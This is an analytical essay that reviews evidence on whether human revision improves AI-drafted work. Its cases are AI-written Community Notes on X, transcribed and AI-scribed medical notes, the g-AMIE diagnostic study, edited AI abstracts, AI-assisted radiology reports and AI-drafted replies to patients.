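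Looking only at notes with a verdict removes the effect of having too few raters, but it also leaves out notes that the scoring blocked for having one-sided support, and it can't show how well the unrated notes would have done. R Street Institute projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected AI notes would be rated Helpful if they got enough ratings. This optimistically assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. The study also identifies AI notes by account type, so a note that someone copied from a chatbot counts as human.

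More importantly, AI writers can choose which posts to write notes on and discard weak drafts. X gives them a strong incentive to do so, because a writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% can submit 500. X calculates the hit rate by subtracting a writer's Not Helpful notes from its Helpful ones and dividing by the total, leaving out notes with too few ratings to judge.

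The largest of these writers, X's own Community Writer, also uses Grok models. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, it submitted notes for only 11.7% to 29.8% of the posts for which it had drafted one, depending on demand for a note. By contrast, a collaborative note starts with someone's request, and the system keeps trying if the first draft fails the automatic checks.

In June, between 7.9% and 10.5% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted a first note ended up with a Helpful note from it, well below the 18.0% that R Street Institute found for AI writers in the earlier period. The two figures cover different sets of writers and count success differently, so they don't prove that AI notes got worse. Even 7.9% is more than four times the 1.8% for collaborative notes.

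To measure what human suggestions add, X would need to compare notes on similar posts with and without suggestions. It could randomly choose half of the posts on which contributors request a collaborative note, publish Grok's first draft unchanged on those, and accept suggestions on the rest. Both sets of notes would need enough raters to reach a verdict.

### Proposed remedies

De and colleagues' first proposal is to stop discarding the ratings of earlier versions. The system could use changes in the ratings of people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else would rate the new one. For example, if ten people rated the first draft and four return and all prefer the new version, the system could raise its estimate of how the other six would rate it. Reminding earlier raters to come back would make these estimates more reliable.

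This would probably help with the shortage of raters, but it carries the same risk as keeping a "reviewed" label on rewritten text. It would be safest for small changes that someone has checked.

They also suggest showing contributors which kinds of suggestion tend to work, and making it clearer that a rating without a suggestion is welcome. Both would be easy to try. A third idea is for the system to choose suggestions partly by how well similar ones have worked. That seems premature while the evidence comes from 285 revisions, in which layout ranks about as high as accuracy.

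R Street Institute wants X to direct raters towards notes from writers with a good record. This would get more ratings for the best AI writers, but collaborative notes have a poor record, so they might end up with even fewer raters. R Street also proposes adding AI raters, whose votes would count for less than human ones. They could get through the queue faster, but they might make the same mistakes as the AI writers.

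### What has changed since?

When Collaborative Notes launched, Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Engadget that if it worked well, X might let other AI writers receive suggestions too. In their September 2026 account, Miller and colleagues don't list receiving suggestions among the functions available to AI writers. These writers can see a note's status and, if their record is strong enough, counts of its ratings and the reasons raters selected.

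The Community Writer uses this information mainly to decide which notes to withdraw. It checks for new ratings every minute and deletes a note if a statistical model predicts that it won't become Helpful, which can happen after as few as three ratings. Deletion deals with unnecessary notes better than rewriting does, and it leaves raters more time for other notes. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of all Helpful notes while using only 22% of the ratings. But deletion can make an AI writer's record look better than it is, because a note that is deleted early never gets a Not Helpful verdict. Miller and colleagues avoid this by counting deleted notes as low quality.

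The Community Writer also revises some notes without anyone suggesting a change. If a note hasn't become Helpful after one hour, the program researches the post again and writes a new note. It does the same after three hours. Another model then checks whether the new note is different enough to be worth submitting. In June, the program submitted new notes on 1,363 posts, and 78 of those posts (5.7%) got a Helpful note as a result.

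That is about three times the success rate of collaborative notes, but it isn't a fair comparison of AI revision with human suggestions, because the Community Writer chose its posts and submitted a new note for only 3.8% of the posts for which it had drafted one. Its revised notes succeeded less often than its first notes, but this doesn't show that revision made them worse, because it revised only notes that had not yet succeeded.

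Miller and colleagues still describe Collaborative Notes as a pilot and exclude it from their figures, so their newer data don't show whether the looser eligibility rules have brought in more raters.

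## Does human revision beat leaving the AI's answer alone?

On X, Grok rewrote notes chosen partly for their low ratings, and different people rated the new versions. In a cleaner test, independent graders judge an AI's text before and after people revise it, whether or not the first version looked bad. Researchers have run tests like this in medicine and, less completely, in academic writing. In one, reviewers removed nearly all the serious errors. In another, experienced physicians made an AI's diagnoses worse about three times as often as they made them better.

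### Dictated medical notes

Many doctors dictate their notes. In one common arrangement, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, a transcriptionist corrects the transcript, and the doctor reads it, makes any further changes, and signs it.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes through these stages, all dictated by doctors at two American healthcare organisations in 2016. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and counted the differences between it and each version of the note. Two practising physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, a bill or a lawsuit. In one case, the software recorded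 that a patient agreed with a recommendation when the patient had disagreed. In another, it replaced Rapamune, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, with verapamil, a heart drug.

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
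| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes this as a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those are the percentages of notes with at least one such error. They understate what the reviewers achieved, because a note with six such errors counts the same as a note with one. The number of clinically significant errors fell by 96%.

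The transcriptionists made most of the corrections. The doctors then roughly halved the serious errors that remained, although some doctors seem to have barely looked at the notes. Transcriptionists leave a marked blank where they can't make out a word, and the doctor is supposed to fill it in. Sixteen signed notes still had blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

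The study may slightly overstate the transcriptionists' accuracy. The researchers consulted the transcriptionist's version while making their own transcript, so they may have copied some of its mistakes. In a check on 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Neither problem could plausibly explain a drop from 468 serious errors to 41.

These notes were easy to improve for three reasons. Reviewers could usually confirm from the recording what the doctor had said. Many of the errors were obvious, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the doctor had asked for a follow-up in three to five days. Since nearly two-thirds of the transcripts contained a serious error, reviewers had few good notes to make worse.

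Newer note-taking software is harder to check. An "AI scribe" records the whole consultation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. O'Kane and colleagues report estimates that scribes invent 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and wrongly leave out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. If left uncorrected, 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

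O'Kane and colleagues cite the dictation study as evidence that reviewing AI-generated notes makes a meaningful difference. The study is good evidence for reviewing transcripts, but reviewers may catch a much smaller share of the mistakes in an AI scribe's summaries. A transcriptionist can compare a transcript with the recording word by word. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the conversation, so a doctor reviewing it has to remember what was said and notice that something important is missing.

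### Physicians who edit an AI's diagnosis

A reviewer can't check a diagnosis against a recording. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, the version of Google's medical chatbot whose work a physician reviews afterwards. Each of the 60 cases went as follows:

1. An actor plays a patient and describes the symptoms to g-AMIE by text. g-AMIE asks questions but mustn't offer a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program checks each message before the patient sees it.
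2. g-AMIE writes up the case, with a list of possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician with more than five years' experience reads the conversation and the drafts and edits anything that needs changing. The physician then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.
4. Another physician, who knows the correct diagnosis, rates the drafts from before and after the edits.

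The actors also acted out each case for two human clinicians: an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both followed the same rules as the AI and wrote the same documents. The reviewing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had written a draft. The study therefore shows what the same pool of reviewers did with better and worse drafts of the same cases.

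g-AMIE's drafts were the better ones. According to an automated grader, the correct condition came first on the list in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases. The figure was 53.3% for the primary care physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Editing improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%), and left their quality unchanged in the other 43. By contrast, editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of the primary care physicians' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. If an edit to the AI's diagnoses were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that editing did harm, and there is very little sign that it helped.

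Edits to the AI's plans generally made the choice of tests worse and the arrangements for follow-up better. Editing also made the case notes more complete, but the AI's notes improved less than the clinicians' did. It did not clearly improve the notes' accuracy or readability, even though many of the edits to the AI's notes were meant to shorten them.

### Why didn't the edits help?

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why edits tended to lower the quality of the AI's diagnoses and raise the quality of the clinicians'. This seems unlikely in the strict statistical sense, because nobody picked the AI's drafts for their high ratings. If the changes in ratings were only noise, about as many ratings should have risen as fallen.

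A looser version of the idea is more convincing. Each reviewer may have revised the draft towards what they would have written themselves, which would improve a draft worse than their own work and worsen a better one. Testing this would require knowing how well the reviewing physicians diagnose such cases unaided, which the study didn't measure.

Some edits may also have served purposes that the ratings didn't measure. The AI's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and reviewers often cut its reasons for the diagnoses. A busy doctor might welcome the shorter note, while a rater might find the diagnoses less well supported. Some reviewers were also thinking about billing, or about the next doctor to read the file.

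The reviewers and raters disagreed about what needed changing. Reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a clinically significant edit. Raters thought that the reviewer had edited the message to the patient inappropriately in 43.3% of the AI's cases. Each case had only one rating, according to Google's own summary of the study, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025). The rater deserves more trust on the diagnosis because they had the answer, but a disagreement about the wording of a message is one physician's opinion against another's.

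The ratings may also undervalue the correction of rare but dangerous mistakes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. g-AMIE made up or lost details like this about as often as the clinicians misremembered them, and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such errors. Correcting one such error could matter more to patients than slightly worse lists of diagnoses in several other cases.

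### What did the review cost?

Physicians took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than a whole consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Review still takes more physician time than sending the AI's message unreviewed, and in interviews the physicians described it as mentally demanding.

Diagnosis and treatment are regulated, and a licensed professional has to take responsibility for them. A clinic might therefore need a physician's approval of the AI's answer even if the physician's edits didn't improve diagnoses on average, though it could still ask the physician to edit less.

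The study's artificial setting probably held the reviewers back. They had no training in the task, the interface was new to them, and they couldn't message the patient to check a detail. Vedadi and colleagues expect physicians with more practice to get better results from the same system, which is reasonable but untested. Actors performing written cases are also easier to interview than real patients, who forget things and digress. Everyone who wrote the study works for Google's parent company. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, and a newer model might leave reviewers even less to correct.

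### Editing AI-written abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues tested how people edit AI-written abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers published that year. They then gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to edit. Some people received the AI's abstracts and others the published ones, and about half of each group knew which kind they had.

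Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one and scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and the majority decided. To encourage careful work, the researchers picked one of each editor's three abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if the reviewers had accepted it.

| Who wrote the abstract? | Did the editor know? | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
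|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant. Edited AI abstracts did about as well as edited human ones and needed fewer changes. But the reviewers never saw GPT-4o's unedited abstracts, which might have done just as well, so it's unclear from these figures whether editing helped.

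Abstracts with more edits were somewhat more likely to be accepted, but this doesn't show that editing helped, because the editors chose how much to change and those who changed more may simply have been more careful writers. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the amount of editing helps explain why AI abstracts did better when the editor knew their source. This doesn't fit the averages, because editors who knew the source made fewer changes. If telling them made a difference at all, it probably affected the kind of changes they made.

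### What the keystrokes add

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of every keystroke from 869 editing sessions, leaving out 22 in which the editor appeared to have used AI. They divided each session into bursts of editing, starting a new burst when the editor paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text. A program then scored the text before and after each burst on five aspects of style, including "agency" (how clearly a sentence shows who is doing what) and "coherence" (how well the sentences connect).

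On average, editors improved the weakest quarter of passages, especially when they replaced words in place. In the strongest quarter, every type of edit lowered the scores. A passage's initial quality explained about 8.5% of the variation in how much it improved, while whether a person or an AI had written the abstract explained only 0.4%.

Almost any change would produce some of this pattern, so the pattern by itself doesn't show that people should leave good passages as they are. Suppose a program gives a sentence a high score for clarity because its subject comes first. If an editor rewrites the sentence for some other reason, such as to add a missing fact, the subject will probably move to a more typical position and the score will fall. An unusually low score will tend to rise for the same reason. This is regression to the mean, which does apply here because Da Silva and colleagues grouped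 the passages by their starting scores.

Another experiment in the same study adds to this suspicion. Da Silva and colleagues gave two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the scoring criteria and had them edit the original abstracts. The models raised the lower-scoring half from the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. In the higher-scoring half, they lowered coherence by about 14 percentile points and improved only economy, a measure of how efficiently the text conveys information. Since such different editors all seem to spoil strong writing, the scoring method may be partly responsible, though people and language models may also share a habit of making needless changes to good prose. A test would be to have a program make random, harmless changes of wording and see whether the scores of the strongest passages fell by as much.

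Scores for whole abstracts are less open to this problem because they don't depend on picking out the best and worst passages. Editing changed these scores very little. After editing, the AI's abstracts scored higher for economy and lower for agency, with no significant change in the other three aspects. The published abstracts' scores didn't change significantly in any of the five.

All of these scores measure style. If GPT-4o had claimed that a method was twice as fast when it was only slightly faster, an editor who corrected the claim would have improved the abstract without necessarily raising any score.

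### How knowing the source changed the editing

Telling editors that an AI had written the abstract changed how the more educated among them worked. Among people with at least a master's degree, who accounted for 37% of the data, the share of editing bursts that restructured whole sentences fell by 16.1 percentage points, and the share that replaced words or phrases rose by 18.8 points. When these editors learned that a person had written the abstract, the share of restructuring rose by 11.1 points and the share of replacement fell by 17.7 points. Editors with less education worked in much the same way whatever the source.

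Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI writing, which made experts unwilling to engage deeply with the text. That may be right, but the change of method didn't necessarily hurt the abstracts, since an editor who distrusts a text may make more small, useful changes and fewer large ones. Replacing words improved weak passages the most, while restructuring did little. The editors who knew they had AI text also had the highest acceptance rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

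### Older evidence on physicians and chatbots

People often cite an older trial as evidence that physicians lower an AI's performance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and what they would do next. The graders didn't know which physicians could use GPT-4.

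Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30) because the researchers ran the model only three times on each of the six cases.

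The trial didn't test revision, because the physicians could consult GPT-4 but weren't given the answers that scored 92% and asked to improve them. A physician might have asked one narrow question and never seen the model's diagnosis, whereas the researchers gave the model the full case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The gap between 76% and 92% may therefore reflect how the physicians asked as much as how they judged the replies. The g-AMIE study comes closer to testing revision, because every physician began with a complete draft.

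The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues don't isolate the effect of revision either. They found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Since the person alone was sometimes better than the AI, the average losses don't show that people made the AI's answers worse.

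*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzed the 74 studies in a recent meta-analysis that had reached the same discouraging conclusion. It suggests that the experiments may have put participants at a disadvantage, because most gave them little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. There was tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants afterwards whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

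These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. Still, feedback would be easy to try in a revision system. When a later test confirms or rules out a diagnosis, the hospital could show the result to the physician who edited the AI's draft. Over time, physicians might learn which of the AI's mistakes they are good at catching and which of their own changes tend to do harm.

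### Does the gain shrink as the first version improves?

The break-even formula predicts that revision will help less as the AI's first answers improve, provided that reviewers' repair and damage rates stay the same. Much of the evidence fits. The biggest gain was in the software's transcripts, where only 36% of notes started without a clinically significant error. In the g-AMIE study, reviewers improved the clinicians' weaker diagnoses more often than the AI's stronger ones. Edits to the AI's plans also fit the pattern. They worsened g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was particularly good, but improved its follow-up arrangements, which were weaker than those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

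However, the quality of the first version can't fully explain whether revision helps. When the dictated notes reached the doctors for signing, 85% were free of clinically significant errors, and the doctors raised this to 92%. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's work also started with drafts that were right about four times in five, but their edits did the diagnoses more harm than good.

The difference most likely arose because the signing doctors knew something the draft didn't contain. They had met the patient and dictated the note themselves, so they could recognise a wrong drug or a missing "not". A physician who reviewed g-AMIE's work had only the conversation that g-AMIE had already used, and could improve the diagnosis only by reasoning about it better than the AI had.

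This may also be why the clinicians' drafts didn't improve more. The primary care physicians often failed to put the correct condition first, which left plenty of room for improvement, but edits improved the diagnoses in only 12 of their 60 cases. The physicians had covered only 40% of the symptoms that the case writers thought a clinician should ask about, compared with 64% for g-AMIE. If nobody had asked whether the patient's pain spread to the arm, the reviewer couldn't find the answer in the transcript.

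The abstracts are another exception. Editors had the most room to improve coherence, since the AI's abstracts were less coherent than the published ones, but it didn't change significantly. Fixing it might mean reordering the whole abstract, and the editors mostly worked on a phrase at a time. Reviewers can leave even a large weakness in place if fixing it takes more work than they are willing to do.

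Predicting from these studies how people will do with the best current models is risky, because the AI drafts in them came from models that are now well out of date. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes to repair, but reviewers might also do less damage to a better draft. In the experiment with abstracts, editors changed less when they found the text more readable. If physicians likewise leave a convincing diagnosis alone, both the harm from needless edits and the benefit of good ones could shrink.

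A hospital could also direct physicians to the parts of a draft where their edits are most likely to help. With a system like g-AMIE, physicians could freely correct misreported symptoms and add follow-up appointments, but would have to give a reason before removing a diagnosis. The hospital could then compare this arrangement with unrestricted editing on the same cases.

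## Does starting from an AI answer beat working without one?

The physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better, but they might still have done better with its drafts than without them. Finding out requires a comparison with people working without AI.

Studies can compare starting from an AI draft with working without one by measuring the quality of the finished work, the time it takes, or *uptake*, meaning how often people use the draft when a system offers one. They often show a gain in only one of these. For example, a doctor may open every draft, delete most of it and take just as long as before, yet uptake would still look high if it were measured by counting opened drafts.

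### Twelve thousand radiographs

Radiologists usually dictate X-ray reports from scratch or from a template. At Northwestern, a 12-hospital American health system, a model built in-house drafts the report within seconds of the X-ray, and the radiologist can load the draft into the usual dictation software and edit it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 readings from late 2023 and early 2024 in which radiologists used the draft with the last 11,980 readings by the same radiologists before they first used the model. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays.

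The estimated average time per reading fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a saving of about 29 seconds, or 15.5%. The true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. The paper also reports a total saving of just over 63 hours, which is about 19 seconds per reading. The 29-second estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between radiologists, so those who read the most X-rays may have saved less time than average.

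Comparing radiologists with their own earlier work keeps naturally fast readers from distorting the result, but some other change at the hospitals could still have made everyone quicker. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at others in the same departments who didn't use the model, and found no sign that they had sped up.

The choice of X-rays is harder to deal with, because radiologists decided when to load the draft. If they did so mainly when the X-ray looked simple or the draft looked right, those readings would have been quick anyway. The earlier readings included whatever X-rays came up, easy or hard. The study also counted only radiologists who had used drafts at least ten times, which left out anyone who tried them a few times and gave up.

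Quality didn't detectably change. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. These numbers are so small that the true rate could have roughly doubled or halved without a clear difference appearing. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, so they could easily have missed a small change in quality.

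The radiologists edited the drafts heavily. They made 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray, and 63 for other X-rays. But nobody rated the unedited drafts, so the study can't show whether the editing improved the reports.

### Two reports for every patient

Huang and colleagues note that having two radiologists read the same X-ray would be a better comparison. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind at three Chinese hospitals. The model, Janus-Pro-CXR, is adapted from an open DeepSeek model and is small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists either to edit the model's reports or to write their own. Each of 296 patients got one report from each group, and five radiologists with more experience scored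 the reports from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Without AI | Editing the AI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Average time | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |
| Average time with three or more findings | 197.6 seconds | 165.1 seconds |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Both groups read the same X-rays and the radiologists didn't choose their group, so neither easier cases nor enthusiasm for AI can explain the gap. This is much better evidence that the drafts caused the gap than the Northwestern study provides.

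The weak point is that each group had only ten radiologists. One group could by chance have been slightly better at writing reports, and its advantage would show up on patient after patient. Bai and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval for the gain in quality (0.216 to 0.283), but they calculated it by comparing patients, so it doesn't account for differences between radiologists. If junior radiologists' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two random groups of ten would differ by at least 0.24 points about 7% of the time, even if neither used AI. The result is more convincing if the radiologists were more alike than that.

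Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, report almost identical gains for the same system, from six radiologists and 297 patients. The trial registration numbers differ, but the 2026 paper describes its own trial as the first prospective validation of the system, so the two results can't safely be treated as independent.

The experts also picked the better report in each pair, and the AI-assisted reports had a much smaller advantage on this measure. A majority of experts preferred the AI-assisted report for 54.3% of patients, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The AI-assisted reports' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.80 for the others. The drafts may therefore have prevented some bad reports without improving the typical one much. That could still be useful, since a junior radiologist's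 worst reports are the most likely to harm someone.

The pneumonia figures are more worrying. For the same patients, radiologists who started from the AI's report diagnosed pneumonia in 16 more of every 100. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a vague observation, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis", into a definite diagnosis. The study's reference standard was the signed radiology report, which the researchers acknowledge is imperfect. Without a CT scan or a record of how each patient fared, we can't tell how many of the extra diagnoses were correct. The raters may even have given the more definite wording higher ratings.

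Saving 27 seconds per report would give a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day an extra 90 minutes. However, a senior radiologist still had to review and sign every report, and the trial timed only the juniors. Bai and colleagues expect clearer drafts to speed up the seniors too. But if many of the extra pneumonia diagnoses are doubtful, checking them could slow the seniors down and offset some of the time the juniors saved.

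### Why a draft can slow people down

Other studies of AI-written medical reports disagree about speed. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 of them. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI help cut the time radiologists took to read brain scans from 61 seconds to 53. But Serapio and colleagues found that editing AI drafts of the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report, took 18.3 seconds, compared with a radiologist baseline of 12.2. The AI drafts also needed about twice as many word changes.

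The most likely reason is that an impression is short. A radiologist who has just described the findings already knows what to conclude, and can write it faster than they could read and correct a draft. A full report has much more routine text for a draft to supply.

The review doesn't show how common either result is. Huang, Zhu and Ni found no two studies similar enough to combine, and rated the certainty of the evidence on workload as very low. They judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias. Only 15 were about people drafting reports with AI, while 66 tested AI systems that wrote reports by themselves.

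They also gave all 68 technical studies a poor rating for how they handled failed or unusable reports. A study that leaves out these reports will overstate the time AI saves, because a radiologist who gets an unusable report has to read it and then start again.

### Replies to patients

Answering patients' online messages can take up a large part of a doctor's day. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a Dutch academic hospital that began offering doctors draft replies from GPT-4 in 2024. The doctor saw the patient's message and the draft together, and could edit the draft or start with a blank page. The software didn't let anyone send a draft without reviewing it.

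Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them. Only 43% of those replies kept more than about a tenth of the draft's text. If keeping that much counts as real use, clinicians used the draft in only a quarter of all replies.

The table shows medians, so the two stages don't add up exactly to the total.

| How the reply began | Replies | Time before starting to write | Time writing | Total time | Words sent |
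|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds | 34 |
| Draft, mostly discarded | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds | 37 |
| Draft, at least a tenth kept | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds | 54 |

Clinicians who kept some of the AI draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who began with a blank page, but 19 seconds more before they started writing, presumably because they had to read the draft. The difference in total time was not statistically significant.

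The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the comparison is between different messages and isn't a fair test. They probably kept drafts most often for simple questions, which would have been quick to answer anyway. But the replies that included part of a draft were about 60% longer, so clinicians sent more text in the same time. Patients may appreciate a fuller answer or just have more to read. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the drafts can save writing time "without compromising the final quality", but nobody rated the quality of the replies.

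One exchange shows what the drafts lacked. A patient who had caught norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The AI wrote that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to wait that long. The doctor sympathised, advised waiting four weeks, and explained which further tests might follow if the result was high.

The AI was cautious partly because the hospital had instructed it not to give medical advice, in order to comply with European rules on medical devices. Many patients were asking for such advice. Every department used the same instructions, but neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, so the instructions probably suited some departments much better than others.

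American hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in hospitals' live record systems. Average uptake of the AI drafts in the live pilots was no higher than 20%. Neither of the two live studies that measured reply time found a significant change, and one found that doctors spent longer reading.

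Many clinicians nevertheless liked the drafts. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, clinicians used them for about 20% of replies and saved no measurable time, but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion than before the pilot. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long. But enthusiasm for a new tool could have affected their answers, and those who disliked it may have been less willing to fill in a survey.

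Computer logs measure time saved more reliably than people's own estimates, but several of the studies that reported greater efficiency relied on clinicians' impressions or self-reported times. A hospital that buys the software to free up appointments needs the logged times, while one trying to retain doctors may care more about how tired they feel.

### Feedback on economics essays

A randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, an AI tool that drafts comments on students' essays for teaching assistants to review, gives better evidence on quality. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of two assignments, students wrote an essay, received comments and handed in a revised version.

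The tool works through the marking criteria one at a time. It highlights the sentences in the essay that are relevant to the criterion, assesses whether the student has met it, and uses GPT-4o to draft a comment. If a student has explained how a tax affects buyers but forgotten sellers, the AI might draft a question about who bears the burden of the tax. The teaching assistant can insert the comment, edit it or ignore it. The box for the final comment starts empty, so students receive AI text only if the teaching assistant chooses to include it.

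Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the teaching assistants, along with their classes, to work with or without the AI's suggestions, then swapped the groups for the second assignment, so an especially good teaching assistant counted once in each condition. Those working without AI had the same layout, detailed criteria and collection of past comments. Using the same criteria mattered because the researchers had rewritten some of them to be clearer for the AI, and clearer criteria might improve feedback by themselves.

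Students whose teaching assistants had AI help wrote revisions that were better by half a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average student to the 70th percentile. That is a substantial gain over feedback from trained people who had all earned top marks in the course. The study may have underestimated the gain because the groups swapped for the second assignment, and teaching assistants who used the AI first could have kept some habits they learned from it.

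Students didn't clearly learn more, though. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on a test taken after the revisions were due. A pointed question may help a student fix one paragraph without improving their grasp of economics. The test was optional, so it is a less dependable measure than the essays.

The gain was larger when teaching assistants adopted more of the AI's critical comments. They probably adopted more when the comments were good. If so, telling them to accept the rest would make the feedback worse, and the larger gain isn't evidence that the AI could do the job alone.

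The AI's mistakes should also be easier to correct when it is too strict than when it is too lenient. If it wrongly says that a point is missing, the teaching assistant can check the highlighted sentences and see that the student made the point. If it drafts praise for incomplete work, the teaching assistant has to notice for themselves what the student left out.

### Would the AI have done as well alone?

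To show that human revision helped, a study must compare the revised AI text with the unedited version. The Northwestern and Dutch studies never rated the AI's unedited text, and no students in the FeedbackWriter trial received it, so none of the three can show that the revisions added anything.

In the Chinese trial, the experts also compared the AI's unedited reports with those of the unaided junior radiologists, and a majority of them preferred the AI's report for only 30.4% of patients. The edited reports did at least as well as the unaided ones, so the editing almost certainly improved the AI's drafts. Physicians had less to correct in g-AMIE's drafts, which were stronger.

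Unedited reports from other AI systems come closer in quality to radiologists' reports. Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a study by Hong and colleagues in which readers found 70.5% of an AI's chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The readers judged that the AI missed something in 18.5% of cases and the radiologists in 17.8%, and that the AI reported something that wasn't there in 11.3% and the radiologists in 9.7%. Editing such an AI's reports could still help if the radiologist's mistakes differ from the AI's, but there is less to gain than with Janus-Pro-CXR.

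An AI draft can also be useful before anyone revises it. At Northwestern, the researchers ran a program in the background that searched the AI's drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that radiologists later reported to the patients' doctors. Its alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while the radiologists' warnings took 24.5 minutes. The hospital didn't show these alerts to anyone during the test. One patient with a large collapsed lung went home from the emergency department after a first reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

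The program also raised 22 alerts for patients whose final report showed no collapsed lung, and it missed nine cases that mattered, most of them small or uncertain. Having a radiologist review each alert would keep the speed and allow false alarms to be dismissed, though the test didn't measure whether doctors would act on the alerts.

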